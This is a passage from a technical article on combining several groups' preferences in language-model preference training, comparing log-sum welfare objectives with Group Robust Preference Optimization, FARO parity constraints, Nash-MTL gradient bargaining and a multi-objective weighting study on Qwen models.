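| Reference policy | 33% / 33% / 33% | 0.500 / 0.433 |
| Sum of DPO losses | 56% / 36% / 9% | 0.688 / 0.342 |
| Implicit rewards, log-sum | 11% / 89% / 0% | 0.545 / 0.466 |
| Win rates, log-sum | 11% / 89% / 0% | 0.545 / 0.466 |
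| Σ log(c − L_g) | 27% / 49% / 24% | 0.509 / 0.444 |

Weighting the losses protects group 2, which pooled DPO leaves far below its starting point. But the resulting policy still gives C almost a quarter of the probability, although moving that probability to the mixture of A and B would help both groups. To keep both losses below log 2, the policy cannot strongly favor either response when the groups disagree. As β shrinks, the policy moves towards always giving B, so it does not approach the log-sum mixture in that limit either.

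If accuracy matters, the first construction is the best one to try, because it is the only one of the three whose optimum is the log-sum optimum for the groups' rewards. However, it requires a set of small add-on models and some sampling, so it loses much of DPO's simplicity.

### Published methods that balance losses

*Group Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) is the max-min counterpart of the previous construction. It minimizes the largest of the groups' DPO losses L_g, which is the same as minimizing the maximum of Σ_g α_g L_g over non-negative weights α_g that sum to 1.

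At each step the algorithm draws a pair from the data, multiplies the weight of that pair's group by an exponential of the pair's loss, and rescales all the weights. It then takes a gradient step on the pair, scaled by the group's new weight. A correction for group size keeps the algorithm from underweighting small groups. If the loss is convex and bounded, as it is when only the last layer of the model is trained on bounded features, the parameters averaged over T steps give a worst-group loss within order 1/√T of the lowest possible.

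Unlike the reciprocal weights 1/(c − L_g), these weights depend on all past losses, so they can keep changing while the losses stay the same. Suppose one group's loss stays 0.1 above another's and the step size for the weights is 0.01. The first group has 2.7 times the weight of the second after 1,000 steps and 148 times after 5,000 steps.

The language model experiment trained Gemma-2B on survey questions from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. The prompt named the country, so the model could give a different answer for each one. The most popular answer in a country was the chosen response, and a random other answer was the rejected one. The training loss was IPO (identity preference optimization), a variant of DPO that pulls every margin h_π towards 1/(2β) instead of rewarding ever larger margins.

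Averaged over five seeds, the robust version had lower worst-group loss and higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary IPO. It shifted weight to two countries on which the model had been less accurate before preference training. This shows that adaptive weights can help groups whose preferences are harder for a model to learn. It provides little evidence about groups that compete for the same answer, since the groups in this experiment did not compete. Each label recorded only the most popular answer, so the training data left out disagreement within a country.

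*Group Robust Preference Optimization* also acknowledges that the method offers no significant advantage when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn, and that it can lower average performance. If a group's loss is high because its annotators choose inconsistently, the algorithm keeps raising that group's weight even though more training cannot help it.

Choi and colleagues constrain the differences between groups instead of maximizing a welfare function. For each demographic group, their method, FARO, computes the average probability that the model assigns to the response the annotator chose. In the simplest version, demographic parity, these averages must not differ by more than a set tolerance. A learned penalty grows while a constraint is violated. FARO compares each group with one anchor group rather than with every other group, so the number of constraints is proportional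 to the number of groups.

For DPO, the average over the group's pairs is E[σ(β h_π)], so adding the penalty to the usual loss doesn't require a reward model. There are also versions for KTO, which learns from single responses labelled as desirable or undesirable, and for GRPO.

Like the weighted losses, this average depends on how consistent the annotators are. For the two groups above, with 88% and 73% consistency, a policy that fitted both perfectly would score 0.79 on the first and 0.61 on the second. A tight parity constraint would rule out that policy, and training could satisfy the constraint by fitting the first group less well. The log-sum objective cannot increase when one group's utility falls and no other group's rises.

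The experiments tested reward models, not the DPO version. Choi and colleagues trained reward models from three small language models on PRISM, a set of comparisons with demographic information about the annotators. They then used the rewards to pick answers on BBQ, which tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question does not contain enough information. With the parity constraint, the bias score on such questions fell from 14.7 to 6.8 for Gemma-2-2B, from 11.9 to 9.2 for Phi-3-Mini and from 11.4 to 9.1 for Qwen-2.5-1.5B. Accuracy on the same questions changed little for Gemma and Qwen and rose by four points for Phi. The baselines were the original language models, not unconstrained reward models trained on the same data, so one cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the constraints and how much from PRISM.

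## Bargaining over each update instead of over utilities

Every version of the log-sum objective so far needs a zero point for each group's utility. Nash-MTL, a method from multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once, sums logarithms without needing one. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*. It applies Nash's bargaining solution to each training step instead of to the final outcome, and treats the tasks as bargainers and "no update" as the disagreement point.

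### The bargain behind one step

Let g_i be the gradient of group i's utility with respect to the model's parameters, and let Δ be a small change in those parameters. To first order, the change raises group i's utility by g_i · Δ. Nash-MTL chooses Δ to

maximize Σ_i log(g_i · Δ), subject to ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε.

Lengthening Δ raises every term, so the best Δ has length ε. The gradient of the objective must point the same way as Δ there, since otherwise a slight rotation of Δ would improve it:

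Σ_i g_i/(g_i · Δ) = λΔ for some λ > 0.

Only the direction matters, so we can rescale Δ until λ = 1. Then

Δ = Σ_i α_i g_i, with α_i = 1/(g_i · Δ).

Let G be the matrix of inner products g_i · g_j. Since g_i · Δ = (Gα)_i, the weights must satisfy

α_i (Gα)_i = 1 for every i.

Each weight is again one over a gain, but here it is the group's gain from this step alone. Nash-MTL in effect maximizes the log-sum objective for one small step, then resets every disagreement point to the group's new utility. A developer who wants larger groups to count for more can multiply each logarithm by a share p_i, as *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) does for tasks. The condition then becomes α_i (Gα)_i = p_i.

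With two groups and equal shares, subtracting one condition from the other gives α₁‖g₁‖ = α₂‖g₂‖. If c is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, the solution is

α_i = 1/(‖g_i‖ √(1 + c)).

The update is therefore the sum of the two gradients after each has been scaled to length 1.

In the running example, suppose the model's parameters are one logit per response, so that the gradient for response y is π(y)(r_g(y) − U_g). (The calculations for this example are again illustrative.) At the uniform policy, the gradients for A, B and C are

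g₁ = (0.133, 0, −0.133) and g₂ = (−0.078, 0.022, 0.056).

Their cosine is −0.96, and the weights are 26.8 and 51.4. The update is (−0.43, 1.14, −0.71), which raises B and lowers A and C. The log-sum step from the same policy, with zero as the baseline, raises A the most.

The Nash-MTL step gives each group 14% of the gain it would get from a step of the same length optimized for that group alone. With two groups these fractions are always equal, and in this sense Nash-MTL equalizes relative progress.

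### How well off each group already is

Adding a constant to a group's rewards does not change its gradient, and normalizing the gradient cancels the effect of multiplying the rewards by a positive number. Preference pairs therefore provide everything Nash-MTL needs. It could run on the groups' separate DPO losses, with no constant c to choose, though Navon and colleagues did not test it on preference data.

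A drawback is that Nash-MTL ignores how well off each group is. Suppose the policy starts at 90% A, 5% B and 5% C, where group 1's utility is 0.84 and group 2's is 0.235. Training on the log-sum objective with d = (0, 0) favours group 2 and moves the policy towards the optimum of 21% A, where group 2's utility is 0.4375. With small enough steps, Nash-MTL never lowers group 1's utility. It can only end at a mixture of A and B with 85% to 88% A, because no other efficient policy is at least as good for both groups as the start. Group 2's utility is then at most 0.245.

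If training starts from the uniform policy, A can reach at most 22% by the same argument. That range happens to include the log-sum optimum. The compromise depends on where training starts, much as it does when the reference policy's utility is the baseline.

Nash-MTL can stop at any Pareto-stationary point, where some weighted average of the groups' gradients is zero and no small step helps every group. In the example, every mixture of A and B is such a point. At 60% A and 40% B, the utilities are 0.74 and 0.32 and the two gradients point in opposite directions, so Nash-MTL stops. Maximizing the log-sum objective still shifts the mixture towards B, because that objective's gradient is zero only where the groups' gradients cancel under its own group weights.

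Navon and colleagues prove that some subsequence of the parameters converges to a Pareto-stationary point and that all the losses converge to their values there. If the losses are convex, this point is Pareto optimal, so no other solution is better for one task without being worse for another. Neither result determines which of these points training will reach.

One of their baselines minimizes the sum of the logarithms of the tasks' losses, so each task's weight is one over its loss. This resembles the log-sum objective, but it gives a large weight to a task with a small loss, while a log-sum of utilities gives a small weight to a group that is doing well. On QM9, a benchmark with 11 molecular properties to predict, this baseline's errors were on average 77.8% higher than those of separately trained models, compared with 62.0% for Nash-MTL and 177.6% for the plain sum of losses. These results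 support scale invariance more than any particular treatment of the worst-off.

### Gradients that cost too much or say too little

The log-sum objective combines the rewards before computing a gradient, so each update needs only one backward pass. Nash-MTL uses the inner products of the groups' gradients, which require a backward pass for each group, or ten passes through a large language model per update if there are ten groups.

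Navon and colleagues tried two shortcuts. Computing the gradients only with respect to the network's internal features made training on QM9 about six times as fast, but the average error relative to separate models rose from 62.0% to 179.2%, no better than the plain sum. Recomputing the weights less often worked better. On ten simulated robot-arm tasks, the full method succeeded 91% of the time and took 40.7 seconds per episode. Recomputing the weights only every 100 steps cut the time to 7.9 seconds and lowered the success rate to 87%. A shared model without the method succeeded 49% of the time and took 7.3 seconds. But steps that use old weights are no longer guaranteed to help every task.

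The near-zero problem also occurs here in a different form. The formula for two groups contains 1/‖g_i‖, so a group with a tiny gradient gets a huge weight even if its utility is high. Its gradient may be tiny because the group is nearly indifferent or because the policy already serves it well. If the true gradient has length 0.01 and the sampling noise has length 0.1, the estimate points in an almost random direction, with a cosine of about 0.1 to the true gradient. Normalization still gives this estimate the same length as the other group's gradient.

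The factor 1/√(1 + c) makes the update sensitive to gradient errors when the gradients point in nearly opposite directions. As c approaches −1, both weights grow without bound and the two terms nearly cancel. At the uniform policy in the example, the gradients are only 16° from exactly opposite, so a 16° error in the direction of one gradient can turn a group's gain into a loss.

The update also does not shrink as training approaches a stopping point. Summing α_i(Gα)_i = 1 over the K groups gives ‖Δ‖² = K, so the update always has length √K. Navon and colleagues' proof uses a step size inversely proportional to the largest weight, which brings the updates to a halt. Capping the weights also limits the updates, but they then no longer solve the bargaining problem.

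*OC-OPD* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids several of these difficulties in a special case, where a small language model is trained to imitate a larger one on text that the small model writes. The two objectives are the KL divergences between the models' next-token predictions, one in each direction. The method bargains over the gradients with respect to the logits at each position, which has a closed-form solution, and then needs only one backward pass through the network. It also shrinks the update as the two models' predictions converge. If every token has positive probability, the two gradients are never exactly opposed while the predictions differ. The gradients for different groups of people have no such guarantee, as the mixtures of A and B show.

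### Nine weighting methods on language models

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) tested Nash-MTL on language models alongside eight other ways of weighting several rewards. Five of the nine methods, including a plain sum with equal weights, work on the rewards, and four work on the gradients. None maximizes a sum of log utilities. The objectives were properties of a response, such as accuracy and brevity, and did not represent groups of people.

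The main comparison used mathematics problems from MATH-500 and three small models: Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, its instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Simple rules gave each response three separate rewards of 0 or 1, for a correct answer, for clarity (visible steps and a marked final answer), and for being shorter than the running average length of training responses. Lu and Jiang trained with a variant of REINFORCE and repeated the comparison with GRPO.

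On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, PAMA failed to learn the task. Every other method improved clarity and brevity, but accuracy fell from an early peak. Under equal weights, accuracy rose from 0.02 to about 0.50 and then fell to 0.36, as responses shrank from 989 tokens to 113. Training on accuracy alone ended at 0.54, so most of the decline came from combining the objectives. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, seven of the nine methods, including Nash-MTL, improved all three objectives. The exceptions were PAMA and equal weights, where accuracy again declined. GRPO gave the same pattern across models.

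Nash-MTL's accuracy fell at least 0.10 from its peak on both Qwen2.5 models. On the instruction-tuned one, it ended below the 0.48 the model scored before training. Exact bargaining steps could not cause this decline, because each one improves every objective. The decline could come from sampling noise, steps too large for the first-order approximation, or differences between training and test problems. Opposed gradients are a less likely cause, since Lu and Jiang found mostly non-negative cosines between the objectives' gradients.

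A second task, IFEval, tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about its response. Here "helpfulness" was just a word count, capped at 150 words, so it conflicted directly with brevity. The results for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model, averaged over three seeds with standard deviations, were:

| Method | Helpfulness | Instruction following | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.715 ± 0.032 | 0.693 ± 0.039 | 0.904 ± 0.027 |
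| Nash-MTL | 0.628 ± 0.307 | 0.674 ± 0.072 | 0.961 ± 0.024 |
| GradNorm | 0.921 ± 0.123 | 0.675 ± 0.088 | 0.772 ± 0.193 |
| MGDA | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.541 ± 0.026 | 0.959 ± 0.019 |
| FAMO | 0.998 ± 0.002 | 0.485 ± 0.016 | 0.987 ± 0.010 |

Nash-MTL has no clear advantage over equal weights. Its helpfulness score has a spread of 0.307, about ten times the spread under equal weights. This may be because Nash-MTL can stop at many different compromises, but three seeds are too few to distinguish that explanation from ordinary instability.

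### When a log-sum step lowers a group's utility

Lu and Jiang also derive a rule for which objectives a step will improve. Let s(x, y) be the combined reward, and suppose a step multiplies each response's probability by e^(ηs) and rescales, as in the earlier updates of the running example. For small η, objective m then changes by

η · E_x[Cov(r_m, s)] + terms of order η²,

where the covariance runs over the policy's responses to a prompt. An objective improves if responses with high combined rewards also tend to score well on it. Lu and Jiang call this the local covariance law.

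With log-sum weights, s = Σ_j w_j r_j, so

Cov(r_m, s) = w_m Var(r_m) + Σ_{j≠m} w_j Cov(r_m, r_j).

A group's utility falls when its conflicts with other groups outweigh its own weighted variance. At the uniform policy in the running example, Var(r₁) is 0.107, Var(r₂) is 0.029 and the covariance between the groups is −0.053. With weights of 2.0 and 2.31, the covariance with the combined reward is

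2.31 × 0.029 − 2.0 × 0.053 = −0.04

for group 2 and +0.09 for group 1. Group 2 loses even though it has the larger weight, because its rewards vary much less between responses. The full update at η = 1 lowered its utility by 0.037, close to the prediction.

Both groups gain from a small step only if w₁/w₂ lies between 0.50 and 0.54. Nash-MTL's ratio is 0.52, but the log-sum ratio is 0.87, so a small log-sum step makes group 2 worse off. The log-sum objective still rises, because the weighted sum of the groups' covariances, Σ_g w_g Cov(r_g, s), equals the variance of s and cannot be negative. Group 2 can recover later, and at the log-sum optimum it is slightly better off than at the start.

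A developer can estimate these covariances from scores that the training loop already computes, but they don't predict every decline. On IFEval, the covariance for helpfulness was negative on about 42% of prompts, and helpfulness fell under equal weights. On MATH-500, the covariance for accuracy was negative on fewer than 1% of prompts, yet accuracy fell from its peak. Lu and Jiang say such mismatches arise because the law describes only a single step. But if the covariance stays positive throughout, a series of small enough steps should keep raising the objective, so steps that are too large, or parameters shared across prompts, may also be responsible.

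They use the law in a controller called COVER, which raises an objective's weight when its covariance falls below a target. With the highest target they tried on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, accuracy ended at 0.435 instead of 0.358, while the brevity score fell from 0.959 to 0.859. A similar rule could protect groups during log-sum training, but it would change the objective. Starting from the policy with 90% A, for example, it would counteract steps that help group 2, because group 1's utility has to fall for the sum of logarithms to reach its maximum.
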